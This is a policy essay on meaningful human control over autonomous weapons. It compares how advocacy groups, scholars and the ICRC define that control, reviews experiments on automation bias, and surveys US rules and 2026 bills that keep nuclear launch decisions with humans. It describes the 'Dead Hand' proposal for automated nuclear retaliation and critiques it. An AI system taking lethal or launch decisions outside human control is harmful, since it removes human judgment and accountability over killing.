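Article 36, a British campaign group that works on weapons law, was the first to use the phrase "meaningful human control", according to Horowitz and Scharre's *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015). In 2011 the British defence ministry said it was "only a small technical step" from a drone that reports targets to a supervisor to one that attacks them by itself, and argued that such attacks could be legal. Yet in March 2013 a defence minister promised Parliament that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". In *Killer Robots* (2013), Article 36 pointed out that someone always sets some limits on a weapon's mission. A promise of human control therefore means little unless the government explains how much control it means.

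Article 36 wanted people to control each attack. The people who plan and launch an attack would need adequate information about the target area, the mission, the weapon's likely effects and why any particular object was suggested as a target. A person would have to take a positive action to start the attack, and those responsible would have to answer for the outcome. One attack could include several targets, but Article 36 argued that control stops being meaningful if a weapon carries out several attacks that each need fresh thought about the target and its surroundings.

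The group based this partly on its view of how the law works. The rule on proportionality gives no formula for weighing civilian lives against military advantage, so someone has to make a moral judgment. The defence ministry treated that judgment as a hard problem that software might solve within 15 years. Article 36 replied that the law gets its force from people who could break it and choose to comply. That argument would hold even if software became more accurate. But it leaves open when the person has to choose, since a commander who weighs the likely harm before launching a weapon is also choosing to comply.

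Roff and Moyes, in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2016), later reduced the case for meaningful human control to two premises. The first is that most people reject the idea of a machine using force with no human control. The second is that someone who presses a fire button because a computer indicates a target, without understanding the situation, does not really have control.

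As the phrase spread, people often dropped the words "over individual attacks". The UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR) warned in *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward* (2014) that the shorter version could refer to control over a weapon system, over its critical functions or over each attack. A ship's captain who decides when to switch on the Phalanx gun controls the weapon system but does not choose each shot. Governments with very different policies can therefore support "meaningful human control" and mean different things by it.

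### What the main accounts require

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre began with the control soldiers already have. They argued that a definition is impractical if it would outlaw weapons hardly anyone objects to. Their main example was a 2014 proposal from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics, which would have required commanders to have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area and a quick way to call off the attack. Horowitz and Scharre replied that commanders have lacked complete awareness since at least the invention of the catapult, and that nobody can call back a stone after throwing it.

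They proposed three conditions instead:

- operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon;
- they know enough about the target, the weapon and the situation to make sure that their action is lawful;
- engineers have designed and tested the weapon, and the military has trained its operators, so that they can control it effectively.

A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range can meet these conditions, even though everything the pilot knows about the target comes from sensors and computers. The conditions are close to American policy, which is unsurprising because each person who wrote them led work on a version of the Pentagon's directive. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), which published the paper, said in a statement that it took no position on whether states should adopt the concept (CNAS, 2015).

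The comparison with catapults is limited because a commander who launches an autonomous munition may not know which vehicle it will hit, whereas someone who fires a catapult knows roughly where the stone will land. Horowitz and Scharre recognise part of this problem when they warn that a malfunctioning autonomous weapon could attack many wrong targets.

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) offers a more philosophical account with two tests. A weapon passes the one called "tracking" if its behaviour responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people responsible for it and to the relevant facts around it. If children walk up to the target, for example, the system has to detect them and act as those people would want. The paper's example of a failure is software that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but had learned to look for snow,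 because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. A munition that had learned to recognise tanks from the muddy fields around them would fail in the same way.

The other test, "tracing", requires at least one person involved in designing or using the weapon to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold that person responsible for its effects. Nobody meets both conditions if the programmers know the software's weaknesses but assume that commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the software. This leaves the responsibility gap that worries many critics.

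An attack can pass both tests and still be wrong. A commander who knowingly uses a crude weapon to carry out an unlawful attack is in control of the attack, and is guilty for that reason. The two tests explain well why control matters, but an inspector would find them hard to apply, because people first have to agree on which moral reasons are relevant and how reliably the weapon must respond to them.

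The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) relies more on concrete limits. It wants a treaty to ban weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain, as well as autonomous weapons that target people directly (ICRC, 2026). For all other autonomous weapons, it wants limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and scale of their use. These weapons could operate only where there are no civilians or civilian objects, and a person would have to supervise them and be able to intervene and switch them off in time.

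The ICRC's 2021 recommendation, *Autonomous weapons*, described these limits as in line with current military practice. Its more detailed 2025 position paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, explains that armed forces generally use autonomous weapons only against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, and that a human operator supervises almost all of these weapons in real time. Mines, which the ICRC counts as simple autonomous weapons, are the main exception. But the ICRC warns that militaries are developing loitering munitions and widening the range of targets, and its limits fit the weapons many armies now want to buy less well than the guns navies have used for decades.

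The table below applies each account to the loitering munition that loses its radio link over a valley before anyone has selected a target. The last column is an inference from each account's general rules.

| Account | Must a person decide on each attack? | Must someone be able to stop the weapon? | Could the jammed munition qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | Yes, though one attack may include several targets | Not among its 2013 requirements | Probably not, because nobody would know why the software chose a particular vehicle |
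| Horowitz and Scharre | No | No | Yes, if the commander knew enough about the valley and the weapon |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Not always | Not always | Only if the software can cope with whatever is in the valley and someone understands and answers for its use |
| ICRC | A person must judge whether the attack is lawful | Yes | No, because nobody could supervise it or switch it off |
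| American policy | No | Only for supervised weapons | Yes, if it passes the Pentagon's reviews and stays within its time and area |

### Why the United States prefers "judgment"

In *U.S. Supports Continued Substantive Discussion of LAWS in the CCW* (2016), a statement to a UN meeting on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), American diplomats explained why they avoid the phrase "meaningful human control". They shared other delegations' concern that the term is subjective and hard to understand, and argued that people influence a weapon throughout its development and use, as well as at the moment of attack. The first objection is weak because "appropriate", the word US policy uses instead of "meaningful", is just as subjective.

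Two years later, in *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), the United States made the better argument that an operator might control every part of a weapon but approve its recommendations by reflex, and so exercise "little, if any, judgment". Taking some control away from people can also serve their intentions better. A US Air Force system takes over an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and hands it back once the danger has passed. Automating routine tasks might likewise give an operator more time to think about whether an attack is justified.

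This is a good reason not to judge a weapon by how many buttons its operator presses, but it does little to separate the two standards, because Article 36 (2015) also insisted that human control must mean more than pressing a button when a computer gives the instruction.

The 2018 paper also warned that new international standards could soon become obsolete, and that weapons that would be indiscriminate with today's technology might one day cause less civilian harm than the alternatives. That worry is reasonable for rules that name a particular technology, but it applies less to limits on time and area. Those would still be useful with better software, although the right limits might change. In a 2024 submission to the UN, the United States itself argued that the law should focus on how people use a weapon and what they expect it to do, rather than on how sophisticated the machine is.

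The main disagreement is therefore over whether humans must control each individual attack and who sets the rules. The United States wrote in 2018 that the Pentagon's directive reflects "a deliberate decision" to permit weapons that make targeting "decisions". The United States wants its own officials to judge how much human involvement each weapon needs. Article 36 wants international law to guarantee human control over every attack, regardless of those officials' views.

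### Why a person in the loop may control little

A person who approves every target can still have little influence over what a weapon hits. The reviewer may see only a location and a label, or have no time to check them. Software may also have chosen the whole list, in which case the reviewer can reject targets but never learns which ones the software missed. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly warn that someone can influence one part of a process but have no influence over a more important part.

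In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that Israel's military had used a program called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of Palestinians as suspected militants during the war in Gaza. He based the report on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. One described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that it was a man. Officers reportedly did this although they knew that the program was wrong in about 10% of cases. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said that its analysts examined each target independently. If the officers' account is right, people approved every target with little judgment of their own.

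### Experiments on automation bias

The classic experiments on automation bias come from aviation. In a 1999 study by Linda Skitka and colleagues, students monitored the gauges in a simulated cockpit. Some had a computer aid that was usually right but failed to point out a few events. Students with the aid responded correctly to about 59% of the events it missed, compared with about 97% for students without it. Some also followed wrong advice from the aid even when it contradicted other instruments that they had learned were always correct.

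Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran a much larger experiment on a military task, with about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. After five practice rounds, they did ten more in which the aircraft was partly or fully obscured and they had seven or ten seconds to identify it. In most of these rounds, they received advice from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested and trained or still in testing and training.

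Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds in which they received advice. The estimated chance of changing an answer on an AI's advice was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, peaked at 25% for people with a moderate amount, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Few participants were near the top of the scale, so the 16% estimate is the least certain. This suggests that a little familiarity with AI can make people too trusting.

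Participants were only about two percentage points more likely to change their answers when the researchers described the AI as extensively tested than when they described it as still in testing. Knowing more about AI seemed to help people use it well. Among participants who had done badly in the practice rounds, the share of answer changes that fixed a mistake instead of creating one rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased. The researchers did not assign that background at random, so the experiment can't show that training would produce the same gain.

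These results do not measure how many wrong targets a trained officer would approve. The 23% figure covers both good and bad advice, and changing an answer is sensible when the adviser is right. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, little better than guessing, so many of them had good reason to want help. Horowitz and Kahn argue that ordinary people are a fair substitute for the junior personnel who would do this job, but professionals would have more training and face real consequences.

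Participants also committed to an answer before they saw any advice, while a reviewer in a targeting centre may start from the software's recommendation. Automation bias could be worse in that case. Militaries could test this by asking reviewers to classify some targets before showing them the recommendation.

A more recent medical experiment suggests that professionals are vulnerable too. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues tested 44 AI-trained physicians in Pakistan. Each physician diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT. The group whose advice contained deliberate errors in three cases scored 73%, compared with 85% for the group whose advice contained no deliberate errors. The study was small, and diagnosing a patient is very different from assessing a military target. But the wrong advice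 lowered the physicians' scores even though they had relevant expertise and knew that AI makes mistakes.

### What careful review would cost

Suppose software nominates 1,000 targets, 100 of them wrong, and human reviewers approve all 900 correct targets and catch some of the errors. The number of wrong targets approved then depends on the quality of their review.

| Share of errors that reviewers catch | Wrong targets they approve | Wrong targets as a share of all approved |
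|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80 | 8.2% |
| 50% | 50 | 5.3% |
| 90% | 10 | 1.1% |

A person approves every strike in all three cases, so a law that required only human approval would treat them the same.

At 20 seconds per target, reviewing the whole list takes about 5.6 staff hours. At ten minutes per target, it takes about 167 hours, or seven people on duty at all times for 24 hours. If the extra time raised the share of errors caught from 20% to 90%, it would prevent 70 wrongful approvals, about one for every 2.3 extra staff hours. A large military headquarters could easily provide those hours, at least for buildings and other targets that do not move.

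There is no good evidence that ten minutes would achieve a 90% catch rate, though. More time helps only if reviewers have something new to look at. At the school in Minab, ten more minutes with the same outdated database entry might have revealed nothing. Two reviewers who each independently catch half the errors would let only 25 of 100 through, but if both rely on the same wrong record, the second may catch almost nothing the first missed.

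Better software can also reduce the number of wrong targets approved. If only 20 of the 1,000 nominations were wrong, hasty reviewers who caught 20% of the errors would approve 16 wrong targets, close to the number that very careful reviewers would approve with the worse software. People can therefore reduce mistakes through decisions they make long before anyone approves a strike.

### Control before launch

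Defenders of autonomous weapons argue that this earlier work can amount to real control. Engineers decide what the weapon can recognise, testers find out how often it fails, and a commander decides where and when to use it. Horowitz and Scharre count at least 30 countries with defensive weapons that can fire without a person approving each shot. People control these weapons by setting rules for their use, deciding when to switch them on and watching them work.

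The 2018 American paper extends this argument to offensive weapons. A commander could confine an autonomous weapon to an enemy headquarters complex that is itself a lawful target, much as artillery crews fire at an area. Or engineers could build a weapon that reacts only to something civilians rarely have, such as the signal of a military radar. In both cases, people have already limited the weapon to lawful targets, so it doesn't need to apply the law itself.

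A commander can greatly reduce the risk of mistaken strikes by limiting how long a munition searches, even without approving any individual strike. Suppose, again purely for illustration, that one civilian vehicle passes through the valley every two minutes, and that the munition's software mistakes one civilian vehicle in 1,000 for an armoured one. In a ten-minute search, the munition would encounter five civilian vehicles, with about a 0.5% chance of at least one such mistake. If the army kept similar munitions over the same road for 24 hours, they would encounter 720 civilian vehicles, and the chance would rise to about 51%, roughly a hundred times higher.

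Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss the legal scholar Mark Roorda's argument that careful use of NATO's existing targeting procedures can keep autonomous weapons under meaningful human control. Other scholars insist that a person must decide on each attack close to the time it happens. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control does not require someone to be nearby at the last moment. But they doubt that current procedures are enough, because a commander would need to understand, among other things, the software's weaknesses, its vulnerability to hacking and the likely presence of civilians.

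Another difficulty is that circumstances can change after launch. The United States acknowledges in its 2018 paper that an attack on an authorised target can become "unintended" if, for example, the two sides agree to a cease-fire before the weapon strikes. If the weapon's communications were jammed, nobody could then call it off.

Control before launch is therefore most convincing when the commander can predict both what the weapon will encounter and how it will respond. That is often possible at sea or in a desert battle, but much harder in a town. A commander who sends a well-tested munition into an empty valley for ten minutes may even have more control over whom it kills than an officer who approves each strike individually but does so every 20 seconds, using old records. Article 36 and the ICRC would not accept control before launch as sufficient for the jammed munition, but they should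 not accept the officer's approval as sufficient either.

### Conditions that officials could measure

The accounts have more in common in practice than their general language suggests. Each of them requires people to understand the weapon and the situation in which they use it, and most support some combination of testing, training and limits on the mission. Officials could turn much of this into conditions that someone can check:

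- the longest time and largest area over which the weapon may search;
- the types of object it may attack, and how often it misidentifies them in realistic tests;
- the age and source of the information about civilians in the area;
- the time and independent information available to anyone who approves targets, and the share of errors that person catches;
- the name of the commander who accepted the risk.

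In *Taming Killer Robots*, a paper from the US Air Force's Air University, Cook proposes judging control by time, geography and "discernment", which presumably covers how well a weapon tells one object from another. The Pentagon's directive addresses many of the same issues but sets no fixed limits.

People in this debate rarely discuss what share of errors reviewers catch, though it would be fairly easy to measure. Airport security managers already insert fake images of weapons among real X-rays to test their staff. A targeting centre could add false targets to its lists during exercises and count how many the reviewers approve. The results would show whether human approval works and how quickly it gets worse as the pace increases.

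Meeting all these conditions would still not satisfy everyone. Amoroso and Tamburrini argue in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?* (2019) that human control should prevent failures, keep someone accountable and ensure that a moral agent makes the decision to use force. Tests and records can show whether a military is achieving the first two aims, but not whether a commander who approved a ten-minute search has really decided to kill the people in the vehicle the munition finds.

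## Keeping nuclear launch decisions with humans

Leaders of both American parties say that the president must make the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is much more specific than endorsing human control over most other weapons, which politicians can do without agreeing on when a person has to decide. They agree less on how far AI may shape the information and options that reach the president.

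### Why the rule has so few opponents

Even a very small error rate would be too high in an automated nuclear launch system. A mistaken launch could kill hundreds of thousands of people and start a nuclear war within the hour, and nobody can call back a ballistic missile in flight. By contrast, if a loitering munition destroys the wrong truck, its commander can ground the others while engineers correct the software.

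The rule also matches existing practice. Only the president can order a nuclear attack, and military crews check the order's codes before they fire. A ban on launch decisions by AI takes no power away from the president, so it avoids a much older dispute over whether one person should have that power. Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu, the Democrats who led the 2023 bill on AI and nuclear launch, have separately proposed requiring Congress to declare war before a president uses nuclear weapons first, a proposal that has attracted far less Republican support. The Office of Sen. Elissa Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act* (2026), a summary of her March 2026 bill, states that the launch decision "should remain solely with the Commander in Chief, not machines", a reason that supporters of presidential power can accept.

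The military gives up little by accepting the rule. A nuclear missile that loses contact can stay in its silo or submarine, whereas a loitering munition that loses its radio link may be useless unless it can act alone. The Pentagon insisted that it already complied with the limits in Slotkin's bill, according to a March news story on Newswav. That makes the bill easy to support, but a law would still matter because a president can change a policy without asking Congress.

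### From a policy to a proposed ban

In its October 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing decisions ..." about starting or ending the use of nuclear weapons. This was executive policy, so the next administration could have dropped it. The Trump administration instead repeated the promise in May 2026 with only small changes, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*.

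Lieu, fellow Democrat Don Beyer and Republican Ken Buck tried to write a version of the rule into law in April 2023. Their *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023* (2023) would have banned federal spending on using an autonomous weapon "not subject to meaningful human control" to launch a nuclear weapon or to "select or engage targets" for one. It defined meaningful human control more precisely than most official texts do, as human control of target selection and engagement, and of "the time, location, and manner of use".

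The House bill drew five Republican and 20 Democratic co-sponsors, according to AIP's *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023). Markey's Senate version began with three co-sponsors, none of them Republican. Lieu also offered the idea as an amendment to that year's defense bill, again with bipartisan support, as Kasperowicz reported in *Lawmakers rattled by AI-launched nukes, demand ‘human control’ in defense policy bill*. Congress never passed the Block Nuclear Launch Act, which would have bound the Pentagon. ExecutiveGov described the act as codifying the Nuclear Posture Review, but it would have covered less because it had no rule on the information that reaches the president.

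In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This political commitment has no legal force and no means of checking whether either side keeps it. Russia, Britain, France, India and Pakistan have made similar statements, but the Arms Control Association lists none from Israel or North Korea. The association also finds that these governments have not agreed on definitions and are not actively discussing how to enforce the principle.

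Congress adopted its own version a month later in section 1638 of the fiscal 2025 defense act. AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* reproduces the text, which says that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", including the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". The section is law, but it only states a policy and creates no prohibition, penalty or reporting duty. Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the section, says in its press release *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that the section "ensures" AI will strengthen human decision-making, but the word "should" does not guarantee this.

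The Senate Armed Services Committee went further in June 2026. It worked from Chris Coons and Jack Reed's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), under which the defense secretary "may not use autonomy or an artificial intelligence capability" for the decision to launch a nuclear weapon, unless another statute provides otherwise. The Arms Control Association reports that the committee's own text would bar both AI and autonomy from the decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. This prohibition would bind the Pentagon only if Congress enacts it.

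Shortly before the committee met, Slotkin told NOTUS that she expected its starting text to include her bill. "It wouldn't have made it in there if it were a controversial thing," she said in *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*. She had an interest in presenting her bill as uncontroversial, but the Republican majority did accept the nuclear ban in that text.

### What each text covers

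A launch decision in response to an attack would involve five steps:

- Warning: satellites detect the heat of rising missiles, and radars later pick up the missiles themselves.
- Assessment: officers judge whether the attack is real, how large it is and where it is heading.
- Options: advisers present the president with prepared plans, each with its own set of targets.
- Decision: the president chooses a plan or decides not to respond.
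- Transmission: officers send a coded order to the crews, who verify it and launch.

A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly from Russia to the United States, and less if a submarine fires it from nearby. After the first two steps, the president might have ten minutes or less to decide. The table shows what the main texts say about each step.

| Text | Warning | Assessment | Options | Decision | Transmission and launch |
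|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | Requires a human | Requires a human | Requires a human | Leaves it to the president | Requires a human |
| Lieu–Markey bill, 2023 | No specific rule | No specific rule | Bans autonomous weapons from choosing targets without human control | Requires human control of time, location and manner | Bans launch by an autonomous weapon without human control |
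| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | No specific rule | No specific rule | No specific rule | Calls for human control | No specific rule |
| Section 1638, 2024 | Favours careful use of AI | No specific rule | Favours careful use of AI in planning | Assumes the president decides | Calls for human action and reliable checks on orders |
| Senate committee's ban, 2026 | No specific rule | No specific rule | No specific rule | Bans AI and autonomy | No specific rule |
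| Gillibrand's bill, 2026 | May require senior approval | May require senior approval | Bans AI from selecting targets | Requires human judgment | Bans AI from carrying out the launch |

The committee's ban is the strictest on the decision itself but has no specific provisions for the other four steps. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) summarises it as essentially a ban on using AI to launch nuclear weapons, which is slightly broader than the ban's wording. The 2022 policy covers every step but doesn't keep AI out of any of them. It would allow software to detect the missiles, assess the attack and draft the options, as long as a person took part in each step.

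Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026) would turn most of that policy into law. It would forbid any use of AI that results in "removing a human from the chain of decisionmaking" for actions critical to informing or executing the president's decisions, including nuclear ones. But a later section exempts "systems that are not weapon systems." Warning networks and planning software are not weapons, so the exemption seems to cover much of what the prohibition is meant to control. This is probably a drafting mistake, since the same prohibition applies to surveillance, which usually involves no weapon.

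### Whether AI may help choose nuclear targets

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, introduced the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026) on June 2. The bill would bar the Pentagon from using AI "for the selection of targets for the use of a nuclear weapon" or to carry out a launch or detonation. Gillibrand is a member of the committee, which left the targeting ban out of its text.

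The 2023 bill also mentioned targets, but its rule applied only to autonomous weapons outside meaningful human control, so planners could still have used AI to help choose targets. Gillibrand's ban would apply even if a general checked every target the software selected.

The argument for her ban is that whoever writes the options strongly influences the decision. A president with ten minutes cannot examine hundreds of targets and must trust the summary of each plan. If software has miscalculated the distance between a bunker and a city, the president may approve a strike that kills far more people than anyone intended. Planners prepare nuclear options years before anyone might use them, and the strike on the school in Minab showed that a wrong entry can pass several human reviews.

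A targeting ban would also hamper the military more than a launch ban. Planners have to follow mobile missile launchers through large numbers of satellite images, a task that suits AI. In section 1638, Congress endorsed AI as a way to make planning more efficient and "reduce the risk of collateral damage". Planners also have time in peacetime to check the software's work, which makes targeting less like a launch decision.

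How much the ban would restrict depends on the meaning of "selection", which the bill doesn't define. Elsewhere, the bill lets senior officials approve AI for "target recommendation" in lethal operations, so perhaps AI could still recommend nuclear targets as long as people selected them. The bill also lists nuclear target selection among the uses that need senior approval, although a later section forbids it outright. González, a critic quoted by Responsible Statecraft, called it "misleading" to say that the bill would prohibit the military's use of AI, and questioned Pentagon sign-off on uses such as nuclear command and control. The criticism is fair for warning systems, which the bill would allow with approval, but less so for launch and targeting, where the ban is explicit.

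A workable compromise would let AI find and describe possible targets but require planners to confirm each one with independent evidence before adding it to a plan. That would keep most of the military benefit while addressing the danger that worries Gillibrand's supporters.

### A president misled by a false warning

Even if the law banned AI from making launch decisions, a president could order a nuclear attack because software had wrongly reported incoming missiles. The order would comply with the law because a person made the decision, but the result would be just as terrible. The Arms Control Association similarly warns that promises to keep a human in the loop only partly address other risks.

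Warning systems failed in this way long before modern AI. In November 1979 a training scenario on an American warning computer made it look as if the Soviet Union had launched a massive attack. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no sign of an attack. In 1983 Soviet satellites registered sunlight reflecting off clouds as five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported the alert as a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more missiles.

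Real attacks are so rare that even a good warning system may produce mostly false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a real attack is one in 1,000 each year, and that a system detects every attack but gives one false alarm a decade. About 99% of its alarms would be false. Suppose a second, independent sensor also detects every real attack and wrongly confirms only one false alarm in 1,000. When both report an attack, the chance that it is real rises to about 91%.

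American officers look for confirmation of a missile attack from both satellites and radar. AI could weaken that check if one program combined the two sources and gave officers a single confident answer, because an error in the program could make it seem that both sensors agreed. Engineers would also struggle to test the program. Nobody has recorded a real nuclear missile attack, so they would have to rely on test launches and simulations.

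But AI could also prevent some false alarms. It might recognise reflected sunlight that confused an older system, or detect a real attack sooner and give the president more time. Banning AI from warning systems could therefore make a mistaken launch more likely. A better rule would require that officers can see each sensor's data separately, and that the president is told when a warning depends on software nobody has confirmed. Gillibrand's bill comes closest to this. It would let the defense secretary classify nuclear command and control as "high-consequence", which would require realistic testing and a senior official's approval before use.

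### The argument for automated retaliation

A few strategists have argued that the United States should let a machine retaliate. In a 2019 article, *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin warned that faster and stealthier missiles could leave a president too little time to respond, or kill the country's leaders before they could give an order. They proposed an AI system that would detect an attack and direct American forces according to decisions the president had made in advance. An enemy who knew about the system would have less hope of preventing retaliation with a surprise attack.

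The Soviet Union built a similar system, known as Perimeter. Once leaders had switched it on in a crisis, it monitored for signs of nuclear explosions and for a loss of contact with the high command. By most accounts, it would then have passed launch authority to officers in a protected bunker, who would still have had to take the last step.

Deterrence depends on an enemy believing that retaliation will follow. The United States already has missile submarines that an enemy would struggle to find, airborne command posts and a line of presidential succession. These let the country absorb an attack and respond later, so the president does not have to act on an unconfirmed warning. If an enemy's new weapons threatened to cut off the command system, the government could add backup communications or more protected command posts without giving software the power to start a war. In 2019, Jack Shanahan,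 who ran the Pentagon's AI centre and strongly supported military AI, rejected the idea of an American Dead Hand.

The Senate committee's ban seems intended to rule out such a system, but a supporter of the system could argue that the president made the "decision to initiate the launch" by switching it on, much as defenders of autonomous munitions say that a commander decides at launch. The definition in the 2023 bill would make that argument much harder, because a president who switched on the system days earlier would not control the time of the attack. Adding that definition to the committee's ban would close the loophole without limiting anything the military now says it does.

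## Bills that would write human control into law

In 2026, members of Congress introduced at least six bills on autonomous weapons that covered more than nuclear launch, and the two armed services committees added their own rules to their drafts of the defense act. All of these proposals would keep a person responsible for killing. Most would still let some weapons choose targets after losing contact with their operators, though the conditions vary widely.

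Only one of the six bills has a Republican sponsor. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced the first in March. Besides its nuclear rule, it would bar the Pentagon from using autonomous weapons to kill without human authorization. That provision leaves open whether a person must authorize each target or only the launch. Democratic senators introduced four more bills in the first eight days of June. Kirsten Gillibrand, Mark Kelly, and Adam Schiff each introduced one, and Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced one together. Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Tom Barrett, a Michigan Republican, introduced the bipartisan bill in July.

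A law would last longer than Directive 3000.09, which a deputy secretary of defense can replace with a signature. But if a law only repeats the directive's phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", the Pentagon will still decide what the phrase means.

### The Coons–Reed bill

Coons and Reed's bill would make it official policy to use autonomy and AI as much as practicable, with the Pentagon's phrase as its standard. It would also add two requirements that the directive does not impose on every autonomous weapon, and that a munition that has lost its radio link would not meet. Personnel would have to "consistently monitor" any AI-enabled autonomous weapon they deploy, and operators would need a way to disengage or deactivate one that behaves in unintended ways.

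The last of the bill's ten exemptions could allow a munition that works without a communications link. The defense secretary may exempt a weapon that nobody continuously monitors after finding it "safer and more reliable" for its intended use than supervised alternatives. The secretary must then notify the congressional defense committees, and the exemption fails if any of them objects within 30 days. The secretary could easily show that the munition is more reliable under jamming than one that needs a link, but would find it harder to show that it is safer, because a jammed drone that drifts off course and crashes seldom kills the wrong people.

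A committee's objection might not stop a determined administration. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress cannot overrule executive decisions without passing a law, so a president could argue that the objection has no legal force.

The bill also tries to explain what "appropriate levels of human judgment" means, but it sorts weapons by risk instead. Level 1 weapons pose little or no danger to human life if they fail, and Level 2 weapons pose a moderate or high danger. The sponsors' summary, *RAIDA One Pager* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2026), presents the two levels as a way to scale human oversight. But the bill's duties for weapons do not differ by level, so a Level 2 weapon would not need more human judgment than a Level 1 weapon.

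The review process would be stricter than the directive's in some ways and looser in others. It would begin before prototyping, which the directive does not cover, and would apply to AI capabilities as well as weapons. Each approval would expire after three years. The test office would have to check every covered weapon, however small the program, including cheap loitering munitions it might otherwise never check. But the directive requires three officials to agree, while this process would leave the decision to one under secretary, who would consult the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs before fielding.

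The legal review would also become easier to avoid. The under secretary could "temporarily" waive an updated review "for longer than one year" if the weapon is going to a real conflict or serves a compelling national interest. The sponsors probably meant "no longer than one year". Either version is looser than the directive, whose waiver clause does not cover legal reviews. The waiver would also apply in wartime, when an unlawful weapon would do the most harm.

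Coons and Reed said they were responding to Pentagon attempts to "blacklist" AI companies that insisted on safeguards, according to the Office of Senator Chris Coons' *Ranking Members Coons, Reed introduce bill to require human safeguards* (2026). LegiScan's *US SB4707* shows no action on the bill after its referral to committee on June 8. The bill's language has since mattered mainly as part of the defense act.

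### Kelly's "ultimate human responsibility"

Kelly, an Arizona Democrat and former Navy combat pilot, introduced the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* on June 4. The Arms Control Association names Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, as his partner on the proposal. The bill defines ultimate human responsibility as the ability of a commander or operator to understand the weapon's situation, supervise or stop its use of force, and make sure it complies with the law.

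That definition is fuller than anything in the directive, but two qualifiers weaken it. All the design rules apply only "to the maximum extent practicable". The rules on supervision, intervention and manual control under jamming also apply only "when appropriate given system design". A company that built a munition to find targets without a radio link could argue that supervision is not appropriate for that design. If that argument succeeded, the supervision rule would not apply to the weapons with the least supervision.

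The bill's certification rule is firmer. Before the military could field a weapon that works without human supervision, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation would have to certify that it is reliable and allows for ultimate human responsibility. An independent team would first try to jam, spoof and otherwise deceive the weapon, and testers would have to repeat their work after any significant software update. The director works for the defense secretary but does not belong to the service that wants the weapon, so certification would be a real check. It would also add a lot of work for an office that Hegseth has cut to 46 people.

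Kelly's incident database would include cases in which software selected a target "inconsistent with commander intent or rules of engagement", even if nobody fired. Recording these near misses would help show how often human reviewers catch the software's errors, about which there is little public information today. The bill would also protect operators who report problems, require regular tests of operators' ability to identify targets without the software, and create a Pentagon office to prevent and investigate civilian harm.

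### What the Republican majority accepted

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) combines the two approaches. According to the Arms Control Association, its autonomy language "largely tracks" Coons–Reed but includes substantial parts of Kelly's bill. Weapons would have to allow supervision and intervention, give operators adequate data and keep records of how they select targets. Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026) also reports that the committee adopted Kelly's measure.

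Bloomberg Law reports that the draft would ban lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". The Pentagon already believes that its weapons meet this standard, so the ban would have little effect unless the other rules defined it more specifically.

Roger Wicker, the Republican chairman, could have kept the Democrats' language out of the base text, the draft a committee starts from. Once it was in, opponents needed a majority to remove it. Its inclusion is good evidence that the committee's Republican leaders were willing to accept the rules. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican and one of the Senate's leading hawks, joined Kelly in a separate proposal to study whether AI is eroding soldiers' essential skills.

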